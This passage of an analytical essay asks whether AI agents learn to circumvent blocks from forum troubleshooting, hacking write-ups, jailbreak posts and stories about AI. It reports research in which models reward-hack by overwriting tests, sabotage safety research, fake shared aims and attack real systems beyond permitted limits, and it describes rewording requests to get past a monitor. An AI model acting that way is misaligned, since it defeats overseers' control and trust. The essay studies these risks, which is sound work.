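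If they are right, an agent can read "outside packages are not allowed" and still propose the usual way to install one. Their mathematical argument applies only when the two competing cues seldom appeared together in training, so that the model never learned which to follow. This limits the worry somewhat, because a great deal of human text mentions a goal together with a rule against reaching it in certain ways.

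These experiments all score answers as right or wrong, but an agent whose download is refused has several reasonable actions to choose from. On McCoy and colleagues' argument, frequency in text should matter even more in that case, because the input does not determine a single output. That could favour asking permission as easily as circumvention, depending on which is more common in documents that resemble the agent's context.

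### Ten thousand refusals

A very low probability at each block can still add up. If an agent circumvents with probability $p$ at each of $n$ independent blocks, the chance that it does so at least once is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If an agent circumvents each block independently with probability $p=0.0001$, the chance of at least one circumvention in $n=10{,}000$ blocks is about 63%. A developer who tested the agent on 1,000 blocks would have about a 90% chance of seeing none.

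In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) consider the more realistic case where each query $i$ has its own probability $p_i$. The chance of at least one occurrence is $1-\prod_i(1-p_i)$. They measured these probabilities on small sets of queries and extrapolated from the highest ones. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of their forecasts for misuse, such as requests for dangerous chemistry, were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Much of the risk often came from the few queries with the highest probabilities. By analogy, a few unusual set-ups might account for most of an agent's circumventions.

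The 63% figure assumes that blocks are independent, and real ones are not. One reason is that an agent meets many of its blocks in the same setting, with the same instructions, network and tools. Suppose that one company in a hundred has a set-up that leads its agent to circumvent 1% of blocks, and that agents at the other companies never circumvent any. The average is still 0.0001 per block, so if each company's agent meets 10,000 blocks, the expected number of circumventions per company is still one. But only 1% of companies will see any, and each of those will see about a hundred. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, describe the same effect in repeated attempts at mathematics problems and jailbreaks. The chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts on any single problem, but much more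 slowly when averaged over problems of very unequal difficulty.

Blocks within a single run are also linked, because the agent's earlier actions are part of its context. Suppose the agent in the invented example circumvents the first refusal. That action is more typical of a troubleshooting thread or a hacking write-up than of a workplace procedure, so the weights shift towards the first two, and the probability of circumvention at a second, similar refusal rises from 0.197 to 0.316. If the agent complies the first time, the probability falls to 0.168. In *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024), models shifted towards the behaviour shown in their context roughly as this kind of updating predicts.

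A model's own output can also commit it to a course of action. In *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026) had two small models guess the heights of sixty random British adults, one after another. They tried to use a model's internal activity at one point in the list to predict a number it would write slightly later. The predictions got much better as the list grew, which suggests that the models were settling into a plan. A run that begins with a workaround may well continue with more of them, though guessing heights is very different from network administration.

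### Where the account breaks down

Few human documents resemble an agent's context, which may contain instructions addressed to an assistant, formal descriptions of tools, and long stretches of machine output. When no human document is a close match, the weights $P(k\mid x)$ may depend on superficial resemblances. Xie and colleagues proved that a model can infer the right concept from a prompt unlike its training text, but only if the examples in the prompt carry enough information to outweigh the mismatch. An agent whose download has been refused usually has no examples of how to handle the refusal. Post-training then changes the probabilities, sometimes greatly.

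The analyst also chooses the document types. A forum thread about a company proxy could count as troubleshooting or as hacking. If all the probabilities were known, the total would be the same however the analyst sorted the threads. But the analyst has to estimate them from samples of documents, and a poor division can combine advice for home users and advice for office workers into a single estimate that fits neither. Transcripts of earlier agents may need their own type.

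Reasoning causes a deeper problem, since a model can arrive at a plan that it has never read. If the agent writes out some reasoning $r$ before it acts, then

$$P(c\mid x)=\sum_r P(r\mid x)\,P(c\mid r,x).$$

A circumvention that almost never follows a refusal directly can become likely after a page of reasoning in which each step is ordinary. The AI in Soares's story gets its instructions past the reviewers this way. Estimating the total probability of circumvention across all lines of reasoning from human documents would require knowing which lines the model tends to follow, and few people write down their own reasoning in such detail.

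Agents that learn from reward can go further beyond the text. Pentest-R1, a penetration-testing agent described by He and colleagues, first learned from 500 expert walkthroughs and then practised in live CTF environments, with rewards for success. During practice it learned ways of recovering from its own errors that never appeared in the walkthroughs.

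## Workarounds in troubleshooting advice and in human conduct

In the invented example of the refused download, troubleshooting threads accounted for about nine-tenths of the probability of circumvention. In a typical thread, one person pastes an error message, another suggests changing a setting, and the first reports that it worked. Researchers have studied such threads because the advice is often insecure. Others have observed how people treat restrictions at work and in experiments, and most of that behavior is never described on a forum.

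### What administrators do about "access denied"

Xu and colleagues (2017), in *How do system administrators resolve access-denied issues in the real world?*, studied how administrators respond when a system refuses somebody who should have access. The correct fix lets in only that person, but they found that administrators often proceed by trial and error and end up granting too much access. *From Paranoia to Compliance* (Busch, Klostermeyer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the study covered 486 real-world cases, some of them from Stack Exchange. According to *Multiview* (Shen, Shan and Zhou, 2023), 38.1% of the cases introduced a security misconfiguration. *Multiview* also describes a thread about the Apache web server in which the most upvoted answer was to turn off the server's access control completely.

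Shen and colleagues then gave 20 participants (11 professionals and 9 computer science graduate students) five access problems to fix and let them use search engines. For some of the problems, each participant also had a report from a diagnostic tool that listed several narrow fixes and the access each would allow. A security expert judged 44% of the fixes made without the report to be insecure, compared with 2% of those made with it.

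In one problem, a student volunteer could not open this year's admissions pages. Seven of the ten participants without the report fixed this insecurely. Four added the volunteer to the admissions officers' group, whose members can also read financial records. In another problem, three participants copied a forum command that opened the directories involved to every user on the machine. Nearly everyone chose a safe fix once they had a list of them, so participants seem to have chosen insecure fixes mostly because they didn't know of a narrower one.

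People in these threads are unlikely to correct such mistakes. Shen and colleagues point out that users complain when a system denies them access but rarely when it gives them too much. A fix that grants too much access therefore looks like a success to everyone in the thread, and a model trained on the thread learns from an example in which someone gets an error, loosens access broadly and says thank you.

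Programmers copy insecure answers too. Fischer, Böttinger and colleagues (2017) searched 1.3 million Android apps for code from Stack Overflow, the largest Stack Exchange site. *Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?* reports that 15.4% of the apps, or about 200,000, contained security-related snippets from the site, and that 97.9% of those had at least one insecure snippet. Neither figure gives the proportion of answers that are insecure, which would matter more for a model that learns from the site. An app counts toward the 97.9% if even one of its snippets is insecure, and a single popular answer could account for thousands of apps. Insecure code is also a broader category than loosened controls, since it includes things like weak encryption.

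An experiment by Acar and colleagues had a similar result. According to the University of Maryland page on the study, developers who used Stack Overflow did worse on security tasks than those who used the official Android documentation.

*Mapping the Cloud* (2026) covers about 251,900 Stack Overflow posts on security and privacy from 2008 to 2024. Hashmi, one of the researchers, reports in *Mapping Community Responses to Cloud Security Misconfigurations* that authentication and access control caused the most trouble. The accepted answers mainly offered code changes, suggested which service to use or linked to official documentation, and much of this advice is presumably sound. Hashmi still recommends that people who train language models to help with cloud configuration curate the data so that the models do not learn from erroneous posts.

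### The missing authority

Hardly any of this troubleshooting advice is circumvention. An administrator who turns off access control on her own server may be unwise, but she is entitled to do it. People who ask for this kind of help usually own the machine or run it for an employer, and people in the thread seldom mention this because everyone assumes it.

Busch and colleagues found the same omission when they read 316 Stack Exchange posts about hardening systems against attack. They identified 65 as coming from a professional setting and 17 from a private one, but could not tell for 139 others. A post that doesn't show whether its writer is at home or at work will rarely show what the writer is allowed to change.

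Shen and colleagues define an access-deny issue as one in which a system wrongly refuses a legitimate user. Careful and careless administrators therefore both change the configuration until the request succeeds, and differ only in how much other access they allow. This makes the 38.1% a poor estimate of how often a model would loosen a control after reading such cases. The true figure could be far higher, because the secure fixes also loosen a control.

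Suppose the filter blocks a download by the analyst's agent, and the agent continues the text with the kind of step found in troubleshooting threads, such as changing a proxy setting or turning off a check. Thousands of people have made these changes on their own machines without circumventing anything, because they had the authority to make them. If nobody gave the agent that authority, it has circumvented the filter by imitating them.

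This is a more serious problem for the hopeful argument than hacking forums are. The argument's second premise is that people seldom defeat restrictions to reach ordinary goals. That could be entirely true of people acting without authority, and a researcher who counted unauthorised acts in troubleshooting threads might find almost none. The conclusion still would not follow, because a model can learn to defeat a restriction without learning when people were entitled to do so.

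When the context includes a company network and an analyst, a language model should draw more on workplace documents, some of which tell staff to ask the IT department. That should help, but the error message itself will often resemble a forum thread more than anything in a staff handbook.

Teaching a model never to take such steps wouldn't help much either. If a laptop's owner asks an agent to install a package and tells it to change whatever settings it needs to, the forum's advice may be what she wants. The agent has to learn from its instructions, or by asking, whether it has that freedom.

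### Broken or forbidden

Troubleshooting text also mixes unintended faults, such as a missing folder or a mistyped address, with barriers that somebody put in place deliberately. *Rethinking Software Misconfigurations in the Real World* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) sorts 823 real configuration problems by cause. One class contains 240 cases in which a program could not access a resource it needed. The resource was missing in 165 of them, and a security policy, such as a firewall rule, blocked access in 58.

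It makes sense for someone repairing a system to group a missing folder with a closed firewall, because in both cases the program needs something it can't reach and the administrator has to find out why. The two are very different for someone with no authority over the system, because opening the firewall may overrule the person who closed it, while creating the folder overrules nobody.

Faults outnumber barriers in that class by almost three to one. A general habit of removing whatever is in the way would therefore work well most of the time, which is a good statistical reason for a model to learn it. The habit goes wrong in the minority of cases where someone chose to put the obstacle there.

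Error messages often don't show whether a block is a fault or a deliberate restriction. A filter that silently drops traffic can look to a program exactly like a broken connection, and a permission set by accident produces the same refusal as one set on purpose. Xu and colleagues found that many systems could give administrators adequate information about a denial but don't, and they regard this as a fundamental cause of the trial and error. An employee can often tell the difference from memory, because she knows that the filter went down last week or remembers the memo about outside software. An agent has only the information in its context, unless it investigates or asks.

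### Nurses and barcode scanners

People also work around barriers they know are deliberate. One of the most detailed studies is of hospital systems that check medicines by barcode. A nurse scans the medicine and the patient's wristband, and the system warns if the patient, drug, dose or time is wrong. For *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*, Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues (2008) studied five American hospitals between 2003 and 2006. They observed and shadowed nurses, interviewed staff, sat in on meetings, took part in an analysis of how the process could fail, and read a month of system logs from four of the hospitals.

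Koppel and colleagues found 15 types of workaround, with 31 probable causes, in how nurses used barcode scanners to give medication. Nurses stuck spare copies of patients' barcodes on doorjambs and carts, or wore them on their belts, so that they could scan without going to the bedside. Some scanned one tablet twice instead of scanning two tablets, and some muted the alarms. The researchers judged none of this malicious. The causes included scanners that failed, wristbands that got wet or chewed, carts that did not fit through doors, and sleeping patients who had to be woken for a scan. Koppel and colleagues conclude that following the policy should, with rare exceptions, be easier than working around it.

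In the logs, nurses overrode the system for 10.3% of the medicines they recorded and 4.2% of the patients. The system's override function prompts for a reason and keeps a record, so a nurse who uses it may be taking a permitted alternative. These figures therefore don't measure how often nurses circumvent a safeguard. Of the 31,772 medicine overrides with a usable reason, nurses attributed 24,620 to an unspecified scanning failure and another 5,062 to a missing or unreadable barcode. They attributed only 35 to scanning being slower or harder than other methods.

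Nurses supplied those reasons themselves, and a nurse in a hurry would have an obvious motive to report a scanning failure. More importantly, the worst workarounds would not appear among the overrides, because when a nurse scans the copy on the doorjamb, the system records a normal scan of the right patient. The 10.3% therefore includes many legitimate exceptions and omits some of the clearest circumventions. Koppel and colleagues warn that it does not measure how common workarounds are.

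The same staff also relied on the system. Over a later year, 23,828 mismatch warnings apparently led staff at the four hospitals to change what they were doing, for instance by fetching a different medicine. A nurse who ignores the scanner when it can't read a torn label may well stop when it warns her that she has the wrong patient.

Barcode workarounds persisted beyond the early equipment. Outpatient Surgery's *Ideas That Work* (2024) notes that ECRI, a non-profit patient-safety group, put them among its ten leading concerns for 2024. Workarounds are also common outside hospitals. *Mismorphism* (Smith, Koppel and colleagues, 2015) collects many incidents in which people got round computer security, and concludes that users do so systematically. It traces the incidents to mismatches between how a system represents the world and how its users see it. The collection cannot show how often people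 circumvent a control that stops them, because it includes only cases in which they did.

### Waiting for a green light

Experiments can measure how often people follow a rule, though only in an artificial setting. Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo (2025), in *Why people follow rules*, ran a series of experiments with 14,034 participants, mostly American workers on the online platform Amazon Mechanical Turk. In the basic task, a participant moves a circle across the screen, past a traffic light, to a finishing line. She starts with 20 units of money, worth one dollar in total, and loses a unit every second. The light stays red for twelve seconds. The instructions say that she will earn most by going as fast as possible, but that the rule is to wait for green. She is alone and anonymous, breaking the rule harms nobody, and there is no penalty.

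Among participants who went straight to the task, 70.0% waited at the traffic light, compared with 57.8% of those who first answered questions about how their choice would affect their earnings. People who followed the rule by waiting gave up about 48% of what they could have earned. In a version that replaced the traffic light with a grey area and a cross that eventually disappeared, 59.7% waited, so familiarity with real traffic lights does not explain much of the result.

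Some people's willingness to follow the rule depended on what others did. In a separate experiment, Gächter and colleagues asked people whether they would follow the rule, depending on how many others did. If hardly anyone else followed it, 28.5% said they would, compared with 56% if most others did. Combining this with a later experiment, they estimate that about 23% of people follow the rule whatever others do or think.

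Further versions added other players, consequences or penalties:

| Change to the task | Followed the rule | Followed it without the change |
|---|---|---|
| Six other players visible, all breaking the rule | 55% | 77% |
| Breaking the rule cancels a $1 donation to the Red Cross | 61% | 55% |
| Donation at stake, plus a 10% chance of losing all earnings | 62% | 55% |
| Donation at stake, plus a 90% chance of losing all earnings | 78% | 55% |

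More than half of the participants still waited even when they saw six people break the rule. But seeing others break it did make participants more likely to break it themselves, and *Group Identity and Peer Effects in Rule‐Following* (Bicchieri, Gächter and colleagues, 2025) also found this effect.

Gächter and colleagues emphasise how many people obey a pointless rule at their own expense, which is surprising if one expects people to follow only their interests. The people who broke the rule matter more for the hopeful argument about agents. Between 30% and 42% of participants in the basic task broke a plainly stated rule to save less than fifty cents. A system that imitated the participants perfectly would break it at about the same rate, which is too high to call rare.

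The percentages should not be applied to offices or to agents. The stakes were tiny, the rule had no visible purpose, and the researchers recruited from a narrow population between 2014 and 2018 without preregistering their plans. People would probably follow a rule with an evident purpose more often. The red light also did not block participants, who could break the rule with a click. A person whose download fails has to look for another way to get the file, and many will not bother.

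### What an imitator would pick up from each

The experiments and the hospital study can be reconciled by comparing the situations people faced. A participant waiting at the light has nothing else to do, and following the rule costs her a few cents. A nurse has a patient waiting, a scanner that cannot read the label, and good reason to think she already has the right medicine. Her colleagues keep barcodes on the doorjamb, and examples of rule-breaking like this reduced compliance in the experiments. So people can respect rules and still bypass one that obstructs their work, particularly when it seems to be malfunctioning and others bypass it too.

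An agent's usual situation is closer to the nurse's. Somebody has assigned it a job and is waiting for the result, and the obstacle is often a terse technical error that gives no reason. If a model has learned to imitate people in both situations, one would expect it to obey a clear instruction not to install outside software more reliably than it respects a bare "connection refused". Developers could then take the easy precaution of labeling deliberate barriers as such. This would not remove the problem, since the nurses bypassed the scanner even though they knew what it was for.

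The experiments measure what people do, but a language model learns from text, which seldom records people quietly following rules. The model has to learn respect for rules from other sources, such as handbooks, moral advice and stories about people who got into trouble. Hospital committees and researchers describe workarounds as hazards, while forum users describe them as solutions. A model may therefore have learned that disabling a safeguard is bad practice and still suggest it when the context looks like a forum thread.

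A model that imitates a population may also follow rules less consistently than the individuals in it do. People seem to be fairly consistent about rules. In a similar task that Gächter and colleagues cite, in which participants sorted balls into buckets, individuals' tendency to follow the rule was stable over a month. Some people in a human workforce will therefore follow a rule time after time. If an imitator instead behaved like a newly drawn participant at every refusal, and followed the rule 57.8% of the time, it would have about a 0.4% chance of following the rule ten times in a row. Real agents should be less erratic than this, because their earlier actions remain in the context, and post-training may give them a more settled disposition. But even if a model learns a high average rate of rule-following from people, no copy of it will necessarily behave like the people who always follow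 the rule.

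## Hacking write-ups and jailbreak posts as training examples

People in troubleshooting threads seldom say whether they are allowed to change a setting. Contestants who write about capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges seldom mention permission either, but no reader doubts that they have it, because breaking in is the task they were set. If a model recognizes this implied permission, reading write-ups could make it a better attacker without making it more likely to attack an office network. Otherwise, it could learn that a locked system is something to break into.

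### From write-up to agent transcript

A CTF challenge usually begins with a short description and some files or the address of a server. The contestant works out what kind of weakness the organisers have planted, tries to exploit it, reads the system's response and adjusts until they find the flag. A good write-up records these steps in order, with the commands and some of the dead ends.

An agent's work has much the same structure. Somebody else sets the goal, the first attempt fails with an error message, and another attempt follows. The big difference is that a contestant's task is to get past the obstacle. A contestant who stopped after reporting that the server had rejected her password would have misunderstood the contest, but the analyst's agent would be behaving well if it did the same.

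Models seem to learn knowledge from write-ups more easily than they learn skill. Ji and colleagues followed their multiple-choice questions with 1,996 open-ended ones, in which a model had to find the right technique for a described situation. The five models they tested, of which GPT-4o was the newest, did much worse on the open-ended questions.

Cyber-Zero, the method Zhuo and colleagues used, turns write-ups into simulated transcripts. Two copies of DeepSeek-V3, an open model, play the contestant and the computer. The contestant sees only the challenge description and a list of files. The copy playing the computer has the write-up and the flag, so it can invent plausible output for commands without running them. It may also add a brief hint when the contestant gets stuck. Without hints, the contestant rarely found the flag. Zhuo and colleagues ran the simulation three times for each write-up,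 with a limit of 40 exchanges, and kept only the transcripts that ended with the correct flag. They then fine-tuned several open models on the transcripts that were short enough to use.

The largest model in their main series, Qwen3-32B, improved on all three sets of test challenges:

| Test | Challenges | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| InterCode-CTF (high school) | 91 | 65.9% | 82.4% |
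| NYU CTF Bench (university) | 192 | 4.7% | 13.5% |
| Cybench (professional) | 40 | 5.0% | 17.5% |
| All | 323 | 22.0% | 33.4% |

Training on a wider variety of challenges improved results. A 14-billion-parameter model solved 60.4% of the high-school test with no training on the challenges, 58.2% after training on a tenth of them, and 73.6% after training on all of them. Since the training set left out the contests used in the tests, the models had probably learned something general about how to attack a challenge. A much smaller collection can also help. According to He and colleagues, a 7-billion-parameter model called Cipher matched a Llama 3 model ten times its size after fine-tuning on 300 write-ups from a hacking practice site.

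Write-ups can therefore teach skill, especially once they are rewritten in the form of an agent's own work. Their effect on propensity is harder to judge. Zhuo and colleagues discarded every failed run, which added to the bias towards success already present in write-ups. All three tests were contests, where persistence is the right lesson.

A direct test would need fairly few resources. Researchers could give a model the analyst's refused download a few thousand times before and after this training, and count the circumventions. Testing another copy, trained instead on equally long transcripts of ordinary programming, would show whether any change came from the hacking or just from practice at persisting. No one appears to have published such an experiment. The existing evidence comes from models trained on other kinds of misconduct, and in some of those experiments, researchers varied whether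 the model had permission.

### Insecure code, with and without a reason

Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw and did not mention it. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code, but it also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* quotes the model's reply to a request for philosophical thoughts, which was that AIs should rule the world. The model gave malicious answers 20% of the time on a selected set of questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set, while the original GPT-4o almost never did. Betley and colleagues named the effect emergent misalignment.

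The lower figure is the better estimate. The selected set had only eight questions, which the researchers picked afterwards because the answers were interesting (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026, *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*).

Betley and colleagues also trained models on the same insecure answers, but with the user asking for insecure code and giving a legitimate reason, such as teaching a security class. These models did not become broadly misaligned. The researchers' explanation was that the request accounts for the bad code, so nothing in the example suggests that the assistant means harm.

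Bayes' rule shows why a request could make so much difference. Let $m$ be the hypothesis that the assistant in a training example is malicious, $x$ the request and $a$ the insecure answer. Then

$$\frac{P(m\mid a,x)}{P(\neg m\mid a,x)}=\frac{P(a\mid m,x)}{P(a\mid \neg m,x)}\times\frac{P(m\mid x)}{P(\neg m\mid x)}.$$

Suppose a malicious assistant would slip a flaw into half its answers and a well-meaning one into 5%. Each flawed answer then multiplies the odds that the assistant is malicious by ten. If the user has asked for a flaw, both assistants would supply one about equally often, so a flawed answer hardly changes the odds. (The numbers are invented, and fine-tuning may not work exactly like this.) By the same reasoning, a CTF write-up should teach a model little about its author's character, because a scrupulous security engineer and a criminal would both attack the contest server.

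The classroom result can depend on how the test questions are worded. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, repeated the experiment with seven fine-tuned copies of GPT-4.1. They asked each copy the eight questions a hundred times and again found almost no misaligned answers. When they wrapped the same questions in a note about preparing materials for a class, for legitimate purposes only, an average of 7.1% of the answers were misaligned. Copies trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers with either wording. In GPT-4o the effect nearly vanished, at 0.3%.

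In GPT-4.1, the wording that excused the insecure code also became a cue for bad behaviour. Dubiński and colleagues call this conditional misalignment, and they found it again after mixing the insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. A GPT-4o model trained on a mixture containing 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time in standard tests. When it was instructed to put its answer in a code template, the rate was 22.3%.

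Hacking text is normally diluted by other text in pretraining, and makes up far less than 20% of the corpus. If write-ups have any bad effect on a model's behavior, these results suggest looking for it where the context resembles a contest, such as when an agent probes a server for a company's security team, rather than when it draws a chart. Good answers to general questions about ethics would not rule out such an effect.

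There are also reasons to expect a weak effect or none. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned each of 12 open models on insecure code twice and compared them with copies trained on secure code. Only two models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, became misaligned both times. Three did once, and seven never did. Schreiber and Goldstein also saved copies during training. When a model became misaligned, the last copy saved beforehand had learned, on average, 93% of the coding task, so a model can evidently learn most of a harmful skill before its behavior elsewhere changes.

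Whether people or models wrote the examples may also matter. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) produced strong broad misalignment by fine-tuning on model-written bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. When they used human-written data, broad misalignment appeared only if the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. Model-written transcripts like Cyber-Zero's may therefore be riskier training material than the CTF write-ups on the web, most of which were written by people.

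### Reading about cheating, and practising it

Writing insecure code is only loosely related to circumvention, since the model isn't getting past anything. Reward hacking is closer. A model reward-hacks when it earns a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. For example, it might get around the tests that check its work by making the program exit before they can run.

In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether training a model on text about reward hacking would encourage it to reward-hack. They added synthetic documents (model-written texts in the style of ordinary web pages) to training to change what the model expects. One set, of about 150 million tokens, described Claude, Anthropic's model, as often reward-hacking, and another, of about 92 million, described it as never doing so, but neither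 contained demonstrations of reward hacking.

They then gave the models tasks that slightly invited cheating. Their largest model reward-hacked in 4.7% of cases before training on any documents, 9.1% after the first set and 3.5% after the second. One of the five models did not cheat more after the first set, and the researchers could not explain why. More blatant cheating stayed very rare. After simple training in how to format answers, a smaller model that had been trained on the first set tried to overwrite the test function in 0.09% of coding problems, compared with 0.02% for one trained on neither set.

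More realistic post-training reduced those attempts to about zero and left only slight increases in milder kinds of cheating. In a further experiment, models that showed almost no sign of seeking reward after fine-tuning were then trained in an environment that encouraged reward hacking. Those that had earlier been trained on the first set of documents reasoned much more about getting reward. The earlier training seems to have left them more prone to seek reward, which ordinary tests had missed.

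The documents had one advantage over CTF write-ups as an influence on the model, which is that they were about Claude. A write-up describes a human contestant, and nothing in it implies that an AI assistant would act the same way. (Text about what AIs do is the subject of the next section.)

Practising cheating affects at least some models more strongly than reading about it does. In *School of Reward Hacks*, Taylor and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on examples of cheating at harmless tasks such as poetry and simple coding. According to *Emergent misalignment as contextual role inference*, the models then fantasised about establishing dictatorships and encouraged harmful acts. Schreiber and Goldstein note that the effect was weak or absent in two Qwen3 models.

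MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning on coding environments from Anthropic's own production training. After their models learned to cheat, the models also sabotaged safety research, cooperated with malicious users and pretended to share their developers' aims. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* lists three remedies that worked, which were stopping the cheating, giving the model more varied safety training, and inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that cheating is acceptable. With inoculation prompting, the model still learns to cheat, but most of the other misconduct doesn't follow.

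Replications have been mixed. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained Llama-3.3-70B on 103 coding problems whose tests were wrong, so an honest solution would fail. The instructions described the available cheats. The researchers averaged ten measures of misalignment into one score. Models that learned to cheat without permission scored between 0.25 and 0.36 in five runs, while models that had permission scored about the same as models that never learned to cheat.

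Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, by contrast, found no measurable benefit from permission in the open models they trained. Those models cheated reliably but only occasionally became misaligned, so permission had little misalignment to prevent. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment* also reports cheating without the worst consequences. It is therefore uncertain how often cheating leads to wider misconduct, and the experiments on permission are informative only for models in which it does.

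Jose and Stastny mainly wanted to know whether permission would still work if it came from documents the model had been trained on earlier, rather than from its instructions. They wrote about 56,000 synthetic documents, some 200 million tokens, presenting reward hacking as a useful service that helps developers find flaws. The model seemed to accept this view, defending reward hacking in debates and approving of its own cheating. Yet after learning to cheat, it was more misaligned than models that had not been trained on the documents, with scores from 0.37 to 0.55.

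A second set of documents, which linked reward hacking to consequentialist ethics (judging acts by their results), had the intended effect. Models trained on them that then learned to cheat gave more consequentialist answers to moral questions. Jose and Stastny conclude that training on documents can create a new association but does not easily break an old one, such as the link between cheating and bad character that models presumably learn in pretraining. They tested one model in one environment and used far less text than a pretraining corpus contains, so a larger or better-designed set of documents might have a stronger effect.

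### Jailbreak posts

Jailbreak posts are also about defeating restrictions, but in them the attacker is a human and the target is an AI model. A typical post gives the prompt and often the model's reply. A base model can learn from the prompt how people argue with a model that has refused them, and from the reply how an AI model writes once the prompt has worked, often as a character with no rules.

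Jailbreak posts have little to do with a refused download, because a network filter can't be persuaded. They are more relevant when an agent has to get an action past an administrator or another AI model, such as a monitor that reviews its commands. The agent is then in the same position as the person who wrote the post. If it kept rewording its request until the monitor let it through, it would be using a method that people have documented at length.

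The rule-free characters may matter more. Wang and colleagues trained o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, with reinforcement learning that rewarded incorrect advice. In its written reasoning, the model sometimes began to describe itself as someone other than ChatGPT, using names including "DAN" and "AntiGPT". DAN, short for "Do Anything Now", is a character from a well-known jailbreak. Reinforcement learning gave the model only a score for each answer, so the name must have come from earlier training. Wang and colleagues suggest that such training brings out misalignment easily because the model already has some representation of it.

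A model that learns to go along with jailbreaks does not thereby acquire harmful aims. Betley and colleagues compared models fine-tuned on insecure code with models fine-tuned not to refuse harmful requests. Quanta Magazine reports that the insecure-code models gave malicious answers much more often to innocent questions, such as what they would wish for.

Developers also reuse published jailbreaks in safety training, as examples of prompts to refuse. The same prompt may therefore come before a compliant answer in the pretraining corpus and before a refusal in post-training, so the amount of jailbreak text in a developer's data is a poor guide to its effect. Wang and colleagues used a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had post-trained on data with safety-related requests and refusals filtered out. Before any further training, 7% of its answers already counted as misaligned, all in a few narrow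 areas. Jailbreaks are also used to test models, and several are among the standard scenarios in Petri, the automated auditing tool that supplied eight of Jose and Stastny's ten measures.

Training a model to refuse jailbreaks teaches it to turn down a person's request. It isn't obvious that this training also helps an agent accept a block on its own actions instead of working around it.

### How far permission reaches

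In the experiments where permission worked, it limited how far bad behaviour spread, but the models still learned the behaviour itself. GPT-4o learned to write insecure code for the imaginary class, and Llama-3.3-70B learned to cheat when its instructions allowed it. Schreiber and Goldstein cite an experiment in which inoculation prompting cut emergent misalignment in GPT-4.1-mini from about 20% to about 3%, but they add that the unwanted behaviour stayed latent and targeted prompts could bring much of it back.

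Most safety researchers are more alarmed by the spread, but when an agent meets a network filter, the behaviour itself is the concern. A habit of trying another way in after every refusal, learned from write-ups, would be enough to cause a circumvention, even without malice. Permission in the training text helps only if the model has learned to drop the habit when permission is missing.

In a write-up, the model can at least connect the attack to signs of permission, because the flag, the points and the contest's name are on the same page. Similarly, the classroom request was in the same conversation as the insecure code. Given Jose and Stastny's results, permission looks much less dependable when it appears only in other documents, such as articles explaining that contests are legal. Troubleshooting threads are weaker still, because posters usually don't say whether the owner gave permission.

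Developers who train agents on contest transcripts could state the permission in every one. That would probably help, but results from Dubiński and colleagues suggest caution. They trained GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions, which it had written itself when instructed to answer wrongly. The trained model gave misaligned answers to 11.6% of unrelated questions when that exact instruction was present, and to none when the instruction was a similar or opposite one. In other experiments, where the training text was less like the model's own output, even an instruction with the opposite meaning sometimes brought the misaligned behaviour back. Telling an agent that its work is not an exercise might therefore occasionally trigger behaviour it learned from exercises. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) compared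 inoculation prompting with four other safeguards and found that mixing in carefully selected examples of general good behaviour gave the best overall results.

Hacking contests also set limits that write-ups tend to leave out. Organisers usually allow attacks on the challenge but forbid attacks on the scoring system, and a contestant who follows that rule has no reason to mention it. A model trained on these write-ups could learn how to attack systems without learning that some are off limits.

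In *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment that comes closest to testing respect for that boundary. They trained a model about the size of Anthropic's Claude Opus on 80 production environments where they knew it could cheat. In one of the simulated security exercises that followed, they told the model that it had access to the real internet and was not permitted to attack anything outside the exercise. It attacked an outside company's systems anyway, after describing them in its reasoning as real. It appeared well behaved in tests with no obvious score to win.

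In these simulations, the starting model made no unauthorised attacks until training rewarded it for cheating. Its pretraining data, like any large model's, presumably included many hacking write-ups, so this counts against the idea that such text alone makes an agent ignore an explicit limit. But the starting model had already had some post-training, which may have added or suppressed behaviour, so the result cannot separate the effects of that training from those of the text.

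## Stories and arguments about AI escaping control

Text about AI may influence a model more directly than a human contestant's hacking write-up, because developers tell the model that it is an AI assistant, and it learned what AIs do from this text. Much of it describes AIs defeating restrictions. In *2001: A Space Odyssey*, the ship's computer HAL 9000 refuses to let an astronaut back on board, and AI safety researchers have published detailed accounts of how a system might deceive its developers or copy itself to an outside server. If a model learns to associate AIs with such conduct, a small amount of this writing could influence it more than a large amount about human hackers.

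### How descriptions of AI could become behaviour

In the formula for the refused download, the agent's context determined how much weight each type of document received. That context usually includes a statement such as "You are an AI assistant", which almost never appears in troubleshooting threads or CTF write-ups and is much more common in stories, news and research about AI. Those documents should therefore get more weight than they would from their share of the corpus alone.

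A model trained on statements about an AI can also act on them when told that it is that AI. Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* describes a model that researchers fine-tuned on lines such as "The Pangolin chatbot answers in German" and "Latent AI makes Pangolin". When the researchers told the model in a prompt that it was Latent's AI, it answered in German.

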